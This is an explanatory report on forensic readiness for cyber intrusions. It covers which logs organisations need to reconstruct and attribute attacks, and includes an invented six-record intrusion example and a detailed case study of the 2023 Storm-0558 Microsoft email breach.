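# Forensic readiness: logging and evidence retention for attributing intrusions

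## What forensic readiness is and what attribution needs from it

Forensic readiness is the work an organisation does before an intrusion into its computers so that investigators will have the records they need and can use them without great expense. Most of those records are logs: time-stamped entries that a system writes as events happen, such as a login, a change to a file or a connection to another machine. Good logs let an organisation reconstruct what an intruder did. They may also help with attribution, which means linking the intrusion to a cluster of similar activity and from there to an organisation, a person or a state. An organisation without good logs usually discovers the gap while responding to an intrusion, when it is too late to create the missing records.

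*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on anti-forensics (the methods intruders use to hide or destroy their traces), classes forensic readiness as proactive preparation for a reactive goal, investigating an incident after it happens. Readiness does not keep intruders out.

### Tan's two objectives and Rowlingson's ten steps

The concept of forensic readiness comes from John Tan, who worked at the American security firm @stake. In *Forensic Readiness*, Tan (2001) gave it two objectives: to make the evidence from an incident as useful as possible, and to minimize the cost of the forensic work.

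The concern with cost came largely from a contest. The Honeynet Project, a group of researchers who put vulnerable computers online and watched what intruders did to them, gave entrants disk images from one compromised machine and asked them to work out what had happened. Thirteen sent in reports, and Tan was one of the judges. Tan's paper compares 2 hours of intruder time with 40 billable hours of analysis, taking the first figure from an email that the lead judge sent some weeks before the final tally. The Honeynet Project's *Results of The Forensic Challenge* gives a wider gap, with an intrusion of about half an hour and an average investigation of 48 hours, or 34 hours per investigator, since some entrants worked in teams. Lemos (2001), in *Digital sleuthing uncovers hacking costs*, also reported the half hour and the 34 hours. The organisers estimated that a consultant charging $300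 an hour would have billed more than $22,000 on average for the five most thorough investigations.

This measurement is rough because only twelve entrants stated their hours, which ranged from 10 to 104, and most stopped when they ran out of time. They also had no alerts from an intrusion detection system, the software that watches for signs of attack. Tan estimated that one lead, such as the time of an alert, could halve an 80-hour search. The contest is therefore best read as an estimate of how long an investigation takes when the investigator has little evidence besides a disk.

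Tan recommended that machines send copies of their logs to a separate server, because an intruder who controls a machine can alter the records on it. Clocks across the network should agree, so that entries from different machines can be matched by time. Staff should work out beforehand how they would copy the disks and memory of each type of system they run. "What is not logged is lost," Tan wrote, but he conceded that logging everything produces an unmanageable mess. The paper gives less guidance on how long to keep logs. Investigators want them for as long as possible, but an opponent in court can use them against the organisation that kept them, and Tan allowed that the right period might be anything from no time at all to seven years.

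Robert Rowlingson offered a way to choose. *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) starts from the business and reaches the machines later:

1. Define the business scenarios in which the organisation would need digital evidence.
2. Identify the available sources and types of evidence.
3. Decide which of that evidence to collect.
4. Build the means to gather it securely and in a form that a court will admit.
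5. Set a policy for storing and handling it.
6. Aim monitoring at detecting and deterring major incidents.
7. Specify when an incident calls for a full formal investigation.
8. Train staff in their part of the process and in the legal sensitivities.
9. Document the case, with the evidence for what happened and what harm it did.
10. Obtain legal review, so that the organisation can act on the case.

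Much of the middle of this list is already in Tan, and Rowlingson's additions are at the two ends. A firm that expects disputes over transactions needs different records from one that expects someone to steal its designs, so naming the risk first lets it decide what to keep and what to discard. The intended legal use (a dismissal, a civil claim, a prosecution) then determines how strictly the firm must document who held each item of evidence, known as its chain of custody. But the method depends on foresight. If investigating an unforeseen intrusion requires a record that no scenario called for, the firm won't have it.

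### Alarm, containment and proof

Security teams use the same records to raise an alarm, contain an incident, and prove afterwards what happened and who did it. One suspicious event is enough to raise an alarm, provided the team sees it quickly. To contain an incident, the team has to know which machines and accounts to cut off. To prove what happened and who did it, the team needs the whole sequence of events, with enough surrounding detail to rule out innocent explanations.

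Containment can also destroy evidence. Switching off a machine erases the contents of its memory. Tan pointed out that even ordinary backup software can overwrite the record of when someone last opened a file. The Honeynet Project noted that reinstalling the operating system on the machine in its contest would have taken thirty minutes, but an administrator who did only that would never have learned whether the intruder had taken passwords or broken into other computers.

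Automation worsens the conflict between containing an intrusion and preserving evidence of it. *CUSTOS* (2026) deals with "zero trust" networks, which check every request afresh instead of trusting whatever is already inside, and which can end a suspicious session at once. Ending the session leaves little time to capture evidence before it disappears. The paper proposes preserving volatile evidence before any destructive containment, and starting the capture at a sign of risk, before anyone has confirmed an incident. This presumably means collecting a good deal of evidence about false alarms.

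Records can be sufficient to raise an alarm but insufficient to prove who was responsible. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin imagines Bill, an employee of a defence contractor, who finds that a spreadsheet of staff salaries has disappeared from his computer. Network records show the support staff that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it the evening before. This is enough to raise an alarm and disconnect Susan's computer, but not to establish whether she deleted the file and is lying about it, was tricked, or was at home while someone else used her account.

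The staff would need other kinds of record to decide between those possibilities. Telemetry is the general word for all the records that systems, networks and services emit about their own activity, including logs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on a computer that records and checks what its programs do. On Susan's machine, it might show that a malicious attachment opened that afternoon had run the deletion command. If the spreadsheet were in a cloud service instead, the staff could check two kinds of log. A control-plane log records changes to the cloud environment itself, such as the creation of a new account or the widening of an old one's permissions. A data-access log records who read or changed particular data, so it would contain the deletion and any earlier reading of the file. Data-access logs matter most when an intruder only copies data and leaves it in place.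 The US State Department discovered the Storm-0558 breach of its email in 2023 through a record of this kind.

Whether the records still exist depends on the retention period and the dwell time. The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its detection. If an intruder first logs in with Susan's stolen password in March and Bill notices nothing until October, the dwell time is seven months. A company with a ninety-day retention period would have lost its record of that first login in June.

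Records outside the company are limited too. If that login came from a home internet connection, investigators can ask the internet provider which customer was using the address at the time. But Lin notes that the provider may keep records of this only briefly, or may share one address among many customers.

### From events to a named actor

To attribute an intrusion, investigators reconstruct its events, group it with others that seem to be the work of the same people, and then, if they get that far, name an actor. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe a similar progression, from how an attack worked, through its overall design and the attacker's profile, to who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow along the way, because forensic traces can show how an attacker got in, but determining motive requires hypotheses and judgement. The order can vary,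 since an intelligence source or the political situation sometimes points to an intruder before any technical sign appears.

Reconstruction needs the most evidence: logs, copies of disks and memory, and any malicious software the intruder left behind. Tan also listed sources outside the victim's control, including the attacker's own machine, the logs of intermediate systems, and camera footage of the attacker's location. These matter because intruders commonly work through other people's computers. In another of Lin's scenarios, a man in Greece takes over the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Each machine may hold evidence that identifies the next, but investigators may need a subpoena, a search warrant or a foreign government's help to examine it. Getting these takes time, and logs expire in the meantime.

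Grouping intrusions requires specific kinds of detail. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its rules for doing this, which Wilhoit and Falcone presented in *From clusters to actors* at a conference in September 2025. Analysts usually want at least two related events before they open an "activity cluster". They normally watch a cluster for at least six months before promoting it to a temporary group, which means they attribute the activity to a single actor. Naming an actor requires high confidence and several tracked items in each of four categories: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

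Unit 42 also grades each piece of evidence, from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Its own telemetry starts at A, and analysts mark it down if they find signs that someone interfered with the logging. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and soon passes to another user. At the middle level, the exact tools, commands and settings the intruder used count for more. A victim that kept a list of hostile addresses but no record of the commands run on its machines can therefore contribute little to the comparison.

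Even detailed evidence of an intruder's procedures may not identify a single group. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, tested how distinctive known groups are, using two public catalogues of attackers, ATT&CK and Malpedia. Of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, 52 (34%) had a technique that no other group in the catalogue used, and 73% had a program that no other group used. In Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, only 24% had a program of their own. When the researchers combined all these behaviours with the software flaws each group had exploited and further techniques from the underlying reports, 64% of groups still had no unique behaviour. The catalogues are incomplete because published reports focus on a few notorious groups, and fuller reporting could raise or lower that figure. The count also considers each behaviour separately, so an unusual combination of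 common ones might still identify a group. Even so, the results are a strong reason to distrust an attribution that rests on one familiar technique.

The last step needs evidence that logs rarely contain. A complete trail in Lin's scenario ends at a keyboard in Greece, and technical forensics alone cannot establish who was sitting there. Typing rhythm might distinguish one person from all others, but investigators can name that person only if someone already has a sample to compare it with. In the scenario, the man is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the group's head is a close friend of a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Even if investigators identify him, whether to hold Greece, China, Russia or the gang responsible is a question of law and policy.

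Lin's real example is the 2013 report in which the security company Mandiant tied a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Part of the case came from traces of the intrusions: traffic from blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai, and remote-access sessions that mostly used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. For the rest, Mandiant searched domain registrations and the web for the operators' email addresses, matched the industries they stole from to those China had identified as strategic, and found a memo about a special fibre-optic line that China Telecom had provided in the name of national defence. Mandiant drew on evidence from seven years of intrusions against many victims, which no single victim's logs could have supplied. It expressed high confidence in its attribution but acknowledged that another well-funded organisation next door to the unit might conceivably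 have carried out all the intrusions.

Many investigations sensibly stop well before this point. In *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, who cared more about what an attacker was likely to do next than about which country was responsible, since the country is hard to establish and seldom changes the immediate response. An organisation that plans its logging around its own response team tends to keep what that team uses. Grouping and naming require a longer and more detailed history, which is a separate expense that someone has to decide to pay for before the intrusion.

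## The records that let investigators reconstruct an intrusion

No single log covers a whole intrusion, so investigators have to join records from several systems using details the records share, such as an account name, a session number or an internal address. If one source is missing, investigators lose its contents and may also be unable to connect two other sources that only it linked.

One of the most detailed lists of what to collect from a national cyber agency is *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued with foreign partners in May 2025. A SIEM (security information and event management platform) gathers logs from across an organisation, searches them and raises alerts. The list ranks 14 categories of log for a typical business network, with endpoint detection and response (EDR) first, network devices second, cloud platforms eighth and containers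 ninth. It ranks what to feed into the SIEM, not what to keep, and the agencies strongly discourage using a SIEM to store every log. The directorate's *ASD stakeholder kit* (2026) puts event logging second among four priority actions for any organisation.

### Sign-ins and identity

Sign-in records show which account entered, when and from where. For a virtual private network (VPN), the gateway through which staff connect from outside, the Australian list includes the user, the session number, the public address the connection came from, the internal address the gateway assigned, and the connecting computer's name, operating system and VPN software. The assigned address is easy to overlook, but it is usually the only one visible to other machines on the network.

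On a Windows network, each computer keeps its own record of successful and failed logons, and the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's passwords, records requests to use particular services. Cloud services issue tokens after a login, which are pieces of signed data that a browser or program presents in place of the password, so an intruder who steals a token doesn't need to log in. Microsoft now gives all tokens from the same interactive sign-in a shared session identifier, gives each token its own identifier, and records both in its email, file-sharing and chat logs. When Microsoft announced this in July 2025, it described an attacker who stole a user's credentials through a fake login page, started a new session and created applications to extract data. Analysts previously reconstructed such cases by matching several tables, often with limited accuracy, but they can now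 search for the session identifier.

Some entries that summarise several actions lack the identifiers, as do entries from background processes. The device identifier appears only for devices that the organisation has registered or joined to its network, so an intruder's own laptop leaves the field empty. If staff always use registered machines, the empty field is a clue. A sign-in record can establish only that someone presented valid credentials, not who that person was.

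### Programs and commands

The fields to keep from EDR and similar tools are the program's path, the account, the time, the parent process (the program that started this one) and the full command line (the instructions typed or passed to the program). A record that PowerShell ran is almost useless on a network where administrators use it all day, but the full command may be enough to distinguish an intruder's activity from theirs.

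Windows can record new processes without EDR, but administrators have to turn on command-line logging separately. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, also records network connections and file changes. Downing (2025), in *The logs you'll wish you had configured if (when) you are breached…*, reports that investigators hardly ever find it installed. Downing also recommends allowing at least a gigabyte for the Windows security log and archiving it when full, because otherwise new events overwrite the old ones.

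Process records are weakest when an intruder uses the system's own tools, a practice known as living off the land, because the programs are legitimate and only their use is odd. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in August 2024, therefore advises always recording process creation with command lines. Process records can also be missing, because EDR records nothing on a machine that cannot run it, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off.

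### Traffic between machines

A flow record summarises one network conversation: the two addresses, the two ports (numbers that distinguish a machine's open connections), the protocol, the start and end times and the number of bytes. It shows which machines communicated and how much data moved. The Australian Signals Directorate wants flow records from core and border routers and from the networks that hold critical servers, administrators and software developers. But a flow record holds none of the content and normally no user name, so investigators may not be able to tell from it whether a large transfer to an unfamiliar address was theft or a new backup service. Some routers also sample only a fraction of packets, so a brief connection may leave no record.

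Before connecting to a website or server by name, a computer looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS). A DNS log records the source of each query, the name requested and the answer returned. This helps investigators follow an intruder who keeps one name but moves it between addresses. The log won't capture the activity of a malicious program that connects straight to a numeric address or sends encrypted lookups to a service outside the organisation. If the log is kept on the wrong server, it may also show only that a query came from another internal DNS server, not which machine originally made it.

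Full packet capture records all the traffic on a network link, including its contents. If the traffic was unencrypted, investigators can use the capture to establish exactly what an intruder took. Most traffic today is encrypted, and without the keys a capture adds little to a flow record except details of how the two ends set up the connection, which can help identify the client software. Capturing a link that averages one gigabit per second also takes about 10.8 terabytes of storage a day, which helps explain why the US federal rules of 2021 asked agencies to keep captures for only 72 hours. That is too short to preserve the start of an intrusion discovered a month later.

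### Changes to the cloud and access to its data

A sample control-plane entry in Amazon Web Services' *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows how much one record can hold. In it, a user called Mary_Major turned on a log at 21:33:41 UTC on 19 July 2023. The entry gives the request's source address, the ID of the access key that signed it, and the exact versions of the command-line tool, Python and Linux on the requesting machine. It also shows that her session had begun about 22 minutes earlier, without a second login factor.

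Most real entries are harder to read because people and programs often act through a role, a set of permissions they take on temporarily. The entry then names the role. A field called the source identity can preserve the original user's name, even from one role to another, but only if an administrator has configured it, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. When one of Amazon's own services makes the request, the address field contains only that service's domain name.

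Data-access records, such as the MailItemsAccessed entries that exposed Storm-0558, identify the item someone read, the credentials used and the time. On AWS, customers have to turn on such logging for stored files, and a busy store generates a great many entries. In its table for AWS, the Australian Signals Directorate asks for only the errors from GetObject, the request that reads a stored file. These errors are useful for alerts, since a burst of refusals suggests someone is probing, but they don't show what a thief with valid credentials read. The directorate also asks for all server access logs, a separate record of requests to the store. An organisation that skips those and keeps only the GetObject errors will have no list of what a successful thief read.

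Data-access logs can also miss the copying of a server's entire disk, because someone who reads the copy elsewhere never opens the individual files on the original. The control-plane log records the request to create the copy, and the Australian table sensibly includes all such requests among the events to log.

### Appliances and virtualisation hosts

Firewalls and VPN gateways are popular targets that face the internet, and they usually run closed software, on which customers cannot install EDR. In June 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a worldwide campaign against Fortinet gateways. According to Mishcon de Reya's *FortiBleed* (2026), someone had leaked a database of working credentials after guessing passwords and trying ones stolen elsewhere. An intruder who logs in to a gateway may control the machine that holds the record of the login.

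The NCSC's *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, published with partner agencies in February 2025, sets out what manufacturers should provide. Appliances should record logins, commands, new processes, configuration changes, software updates and attempts to clear the logs. They should also record which process made each DNS query. They should send their logs elsewhere in near real time, along with a regular "heartbeat" message containing the time of the last restart and a digital fingerprint of the current configuration. Without a heartbeat, an investigator cannot tell whether a gap in the logs means that nothing happened or that logging had stopped. Owners should also be able to copy the device's memory and storage.

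In July 2026, an NCSC technical director complained that investigators often still have to reverse-engineer a device or find a flaw in it to get at the evidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed 'Forensic Observability' in Network Devices*. The agency is preparing a reference design with other countries.

A virtualisation host is a physical machine that uses software called a hypervisor to run many virtual servers. The host's logs record who created, copied, moved or deleted those servers. An intruder who controls the host can copy a virtual server's disk without logging in to the server, so the server's own sign-in log and EDR will record nothing. In 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate ranked hypervisor hosts among the lower priorities for logging, alongside printers, but its 2025 list places virtualisation sixth of 14. The later ranking seems right,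 since the intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign worked largely from appliances and virtualisation systems that could not run EDR.

### Fields that help to identify the intruder

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion mostly from fields that connect one record to another. To attribute it, they need details that the intruder brought from outside, which fewer fields contain.

The source address is the obvious record to keep, but an internet provider that shares one address among many customers can tell them apart only if it also has the source port and an accurate time. The 2024 guidance repeats a US government baseline for log entries that includes the source and destination addresses, the session, the device, the user, the command and a timestamp, ideally to the millisecond. It omits the source port, as does the Australian list of VPN fields. An organisation that follows both may therefore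 give the police an address shared by several hundred households.

Session identifiers rarely mean anything outside the victim's own systems, but they group one intruder's actions together, which investigators need before they can compare those actions with another case. Device details can be compared across victims. If the same computer name or the same unusual combination of client software versions appears in two victims' VPN logs, the intrusions may be related. However, these values come from the intruder's side, so the intruder can change or forge them. Tool traces, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or a distinctive command with its misspellings, are stronger evidence because they reflect habits. Times of activity can suggest a working day in some part of the world, though a night shift in one time zone would look the same as a day shift in another.

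Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US and its allies attribute to the Chinese state, shows how little of this evidence may survive. According to the case study by the Australian Signals Directorate, the group has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021 through infected routers in homes and small offices. The source address therefore belongs to an uninvolved household or business. The group extracts valid credentials from the victim's own password database, so the account name belongs to an employee. It relies almost exclusively on tools already present on the system, so the victim's machines may hold no malicious file to fingerprint. It also searches the victim's Windows logs for successful logins to learn the names of users.

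The order and form of the commands remain. An intruder might, for instance, copy the domain controller's disk and then use a standard maintenance tool to extract the password database from the copy. Other intruders do similar things, so this evidence can support a grouping but is seldom enough to establish one. The router may hold better evidence, but someone else owns it. A rented cloud server or a commercial VPN presents the same difficulty, and thousands of unrelated customers may also use the same addresses.

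### An invented intrusion in six records

Suppose an engineering firm keeps its designs in cloud storage. An intruder uses the VPN password of an employee named Ortega to reach a build server, BUILD-02. The server holds the credentials of svc-backup, a service account (an account used by a program rather than a person). That account reads the design archive most nights to back it up. The firm has the following records, with all times in UTC.

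| Source | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | 02:14:07 | User ortega connected from 203.0.113.64, port 51544; computer name DESKTOP-9QK; session V-7F31; assigned address 10.8.0.23 |
| Windows sign-in log on BUILD-02 | 02:19:40 | User ortega logged on from 10.8.0.23; logon number 0x5A3C1 |
| EDR on BUILD-02 (address 10.4.1.12) | 02:31:01 | Logon 0x5A3C1 ran the AWS command-line tool with stored svc-backup credentials and requested the role ArchiveReader |
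| Control-plane log | 02:31:02 | svc-backup took on the role ArchiveReader from 198.51.100.7; AWS issued temporary key ASIA-EX2 |
| Data-access log | 02:33:10 | Key ASIA-EX2 read hull-0001.dwg from the design archive; 41,199 similar entries follow, until 03:21:44 |
| Network flow | 02:40:26 to 03:34:09 | 10.4.1.12 sent 120 gigabytes to 192.0.2.90, port 443 |

The assigned address, 10.8.0.23, links the VPN connection to the logon on the build server, if the gateway had not reassigned it in between. The logon number links that session to the AWS command. Windows reuses these numbers after a restart, so investigators must also match the machine and the period. The command matches the control-plane entry because both show the same service account and role, one second apart. That match depends on accurate clocks. If the server's clock had been twenty minutes slow, an investigator might have mistaken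 the request for the nightly backup. The temporary key then firmly links the request to every file the intruder read.

The last link is weaker. The address in the two cloud logs, 198.51.100.7, is the firm's shared address for outgoing traffic, so any machine in the building could have used it. But BUILD-02 requested the key, and it sent out roughly as much data as the files contain, over roughly the same period as the reads. This is good circumstantial evidence that BUILD-02 read the files and sent them out, though the flow record cannot prove that the data it sent was the designs.

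With all six records, the firm can conclude that someone using Ortega's password read 41,200 named files and very probably sent them to 192.0.2.90. It cannot tell whether that person was Ortega. For attribution, it has two outside addresses, one source port, a computer name and the wording of a command.

Without the data-access log, which the firm might never have turned on, investigators would still know how the intruder got in, which account the intruder took over and that 120 gigabytes left the network. But if the archive holds four terabytes, they could not tell which 3% of it was taken. The firm might have to warn every client whose designs were in the archive. It would also lose a clue to motive, because a thief who took only naval designs probably works for someone different from a thief who copied files in alphabetical order.

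### Containers and short-lived servers

In the example, BUILD-02 still existed when the investigators arrived. But many firms now do such work in containers, packages that run a program with its own temporary file system. The platform starts a container when there is work and discards it afterwards, sometimes within a minute.

Docker, a widely used container system, deletes a container's contents at the end of its life, so investigators will have its logs only if someone has arranged for them to go to a volume, a storage area outside the container (Alfaro March, 2024). The example configuration in Alfaro March's *Forensic Readiness in Container Environments* defines two volumes, but neither covers the directory that holds the system logs, so those logs are lost, as are the application's own.

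Logs stored in a volume on the host last only as long as the host does. Cloud platforms remove servers when demand falls, often deleting their disks too. Engineers also routinely replace misbehaving containers and servers, which can destroy evidence before anyone suspects an intrusion. The remedy is to forward each record to separate storage as the system writes it. If a collector instead forwards records in batches every five minutes, it may miss everything from a container that runs for forty seconds.

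Forwarded records also have to identify the machine they came from. If BUILD-02 had been a container, the platform might have given 10.4.1.12 to a different container by morning, and investigators would have traced the flow record to the wrong program. Each record therefore needs the container's unique identifier and the name of its host, and the platform should log which container held each address and when. Forwarded logs still do not include a deleted machine's memory or files, so if investigators want those, something has to copy them before the platform deletes them.

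### CISA's framework for finding the gaps

An organisation can look for gaps in its records before an intruder does. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a method called the extensible Visibility Reference Framework. The organisation first defines a "visibility surface", the part of its systems that it wants to observe, and then draws up a coverage map, which compares the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue with the records its products provide. The map shows a gap wherever no product yields a useful record of a technique. Suppliers can also make maps showing which techniques are visible with each product tier and setting. CISA (2023) published a workbook covering the services in Microsoft 365.

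A small map for the engineering firm, if it had left data-access logging off, might look like this.

| ATT&CK technique | Record that would show it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| External Remote Services (entering through the VPN) | VPN log | Good |
| Unsecured Credentials (using stored passwords or keys) | EDR | Servers only; none in containers |
| Data from Cloud Storage | Data-access log | None |
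| Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Network flow | Volume and destination, without contents |

The firm would have learned from the third row what to turn on. But a map of this kind describes what products can record, and the CISA workbook assumes that customers use and configure all of them optimally, which few organisations do. Suppliers may also change their products, so CISA's approach depends on them continuing to update their maps. A tick against each technique also doesn't guarantee that the records can be joined, since two complete logs may have no identifier in common. To check, the engineering firm could have a colleague log in through the VPN and use the service account to download a few harmless files, then ask its investigators to trace the download back to the login.

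## Storm-0558: what the logs showed and what they could not

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, using login tokens it had forged with one of Microsoft's cryptographic keys. It also entered 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that reviewed major incidents, interviewed Microsoft, several victims and the other large cloud companies.

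The State Department had the records it needed to notice the intrusion, but Microsoft lacked the records needed to determine how it lost the key.

### A consumer key that opened business mailboxes

Microsoft's identity system signs each login token with a private key, and the mail service checks the signature against the matching public key. Anyone who holds the private key can therefore forge a token for any user. The identity system does not issue the forged token, so its logs contain no record of it.

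The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them at all that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a flaw dating to September 2018 let a consumer key open business mailboxes. That month, the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. The code library it gave developers checked that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was the right type for the account. The mail system's developers switched to the shared list in 2022, assumed that the library made both checks, and added none of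 their own. As a result, the key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

If Storm-0558 already had the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it could not have used it on business mail until 2022. Microsoft does not know when the group noticed the flaw, but speculates that the group found it by trial and error.

The intruders used a forged token to enter Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Outlook, and then used one of its interfaces to get another token that gave access to the mailbox. A second flaw let them renew that token by presenting an old one. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), they then ran PowerShell and Python scripts that downloaded messages, attachments and folder information and could route requests through proxy servers or the Tor network.

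### What a MailItemsAccessed record contains

Exchange Online writes a MailItemsAccessed record when a user or program opens mail. Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* distinguishes two kinds of access. A "bind" is access to a single message, and the record gives that message's identifier. Exchange combines binds within a two-minute interval into one record and leaves out repeats of the same access within an hour. A "sync" occurs when desktop Outlook downloads a folder to a computer. Because a sync can involve very many messages, the record names only the folder, and investigators have to assume that the intruder obtained everything in it. Neither kind of record proves that anyone read a message.

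Each record also contains the client's address, the software it used, the account and the session identifier. Microsoft's *Contextualizing Attacker Activity within Sessions in Exchange Online* (2019) gives an example of two overlapping sessions on one account. In one, the user logs in at 3:42 and deletes a message at 4:45. In the other, an intruder logs in at 4:35, creates a mail rule at 4:59 and changes a folder's permissions at 5:12. Investigators can use the identifier to tell the sessions apart even if both connect from the same address, and to follow an intruder across hundreds of addresses for up to 180 days.

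The session identifier cannot distinguish an intruder from the user if the intruder has stolen the user's token, because both then have the same identifier. The 2019 explanation also relied on the assumption that only Microsoft's identity system could create tokens, which would prevent anyone from falsifying the identifier. But Storm-0558 could create its own tokens and presumably write any session identifier into them. The field that exposed the group was the application identifier, which names the program that requested the mail.

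Exchange also stopped recording binds for 24 hours if a mailbox generated more than 1,000 bind records in less than 24 hours. Microsoft said this affected fewer than 1% of mailboxes and told investigators to treat all the mail in an affected mailbox as compromised. But an intruder who copies mail in bulk is more likely than an ordinary user to reach the limit, so the records could stop when they were most useful. A newer version of Microsoft's guidance no longer mentions the limit.

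### The Big Yellow Taxi rule

The State Department's security team had three years' experience of unusual access to its mailboxes. It used MailItemsAccessed records to list the applications that normally opened mail, and wrote rules that raised an alert when access departed from that pattern. On 15 June 2023 the team noticed anomalous access to its mail systems, and the next day one of the rules, which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts.

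According to CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the anomaly in the records was the identifier of an application that did not normally open mail in that department. The two agencies knew of no other log or event that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA later simulated the theft with its own tokens and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed data.

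The activity behind the alerts could have been legitimate, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State classed the event as moderate but still investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By 19 June it had established that an intruder had entered six accounts, some belonging to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

The State Department had the record because it had paid for a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. But the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this bulky log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. If every victim had held the records, most would probably still have missed the intrusion, but they could have found out afterwards what they had lost.

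### From stolen tokens to forged ones

Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that Storm-0558 had infected customers' devices and stolen genuine tokens from them. Acting on Microsoft's initial advice, the UK's NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. It particularly suspected Apple's mobile devices, but collecting the devices turned out to be useless.

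Microsoft's analysts overturned the theory when they compared the credentials that Exchange had accepted with the identity system's log of issued tokens and found that the two did not match. They first suspected a stolen business key, but on 26 June they found that the tokens were signed with the 2016 consumer key.

No Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, so every request using such a token came from the intruders. Microsoft could search for this unusually reliable sign across all its customers, and it believes that it identified the precise number of people targeted. After Microsoft revoked the key, any further attempt to use it was also certain to be hostile. However, the search could only cover logs that still existed, so the count may miss victims whose logs were gone.

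Published accounts conflict on when Microsoft shut the intruders out. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before it discovered that the key was involved. Microsoft's own dates are easier to believe. It blocked tokens signed with the key from Outlook Web Access on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked its use for affected consumer accounts on 3 July.

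### What the other victims could not find out

The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first told it that Storm-0558 had taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce asked for the records to assess the damage itself. Microsoft turned on premium logging, but this captured only new activity. The company had never collected the earlier MailItemsAccessed data because Commerce did not have the licence. Microsoft had some internal logs, and it gave Commerce parts of the ordinary audit log and a list of addresses to search for. The Board found that these incomplete records prevented a full assessment.

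British victims also had no enhanced logging, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, and the number of emails the intruders took from them is unknown.

Hudak (2024), in *MailItemsAccessed Woes*, describes the same difficulty from an incident responder's everyday work. Buying the better licence during an investigation does not recover the missing records. Without them, investigators can say only that the intruder may have read the mail during the period of access. Another log, the mailbox audit log, records actions such as moving or deleting a message, which can show that an intruder handled particular emails. An "Update" entry in that log may mean that someone opened the message, but Hudak's team could not work out everything that triggers it. These substitutes would probably have added little here, since Storm-0558 mostly downloaded mail and had no need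 to move or delete it.

The start date of the intrusion is uncertain. Microsoft published 15 May 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because the published date was based on the standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days. Thirty days before State's report of 16 June is 17 May, so the published date is suspiciously close to the limit of such logs. However, Microsoft told the Board that it had reviewed logs from May, and that the first malicious activity came some days after the group had set up its infrastructure. If those logs covered the days before that activity, the intrusion did begin on the published date.

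Microsoft's explanation is hard to check because its statement to the Board does not identify the infrastructure. Microsoft's list of the group's servers includes one for handling tokens, first seen on 15 May, two proxies first seen on 12 May, and another first seen on 9 March. The 12 May proxies would fit the explanation. A start in mid-May is therefore plausible, but nobody has publicly ruled out earlier access or earlier victims.

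State found six more compromised accounts after the first six, but investigators found a thirteenth only by analyzing a virtual server that the intruders had rented from an American hosting company. The government served legal process on the company and, on 21 June, obtained a copy of the server's disk. The Board does not explain why State's own records had not led to the thirteenth account. If the intruders had rented the server in a less cooperative country, State might never have known about that account.

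### Forty-six theories of the theft

On 27 June Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, and its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. One was that the group had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography, and another was that an insider had stolen the key when Microsoft created it. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it today. This work was still going on nine months later.

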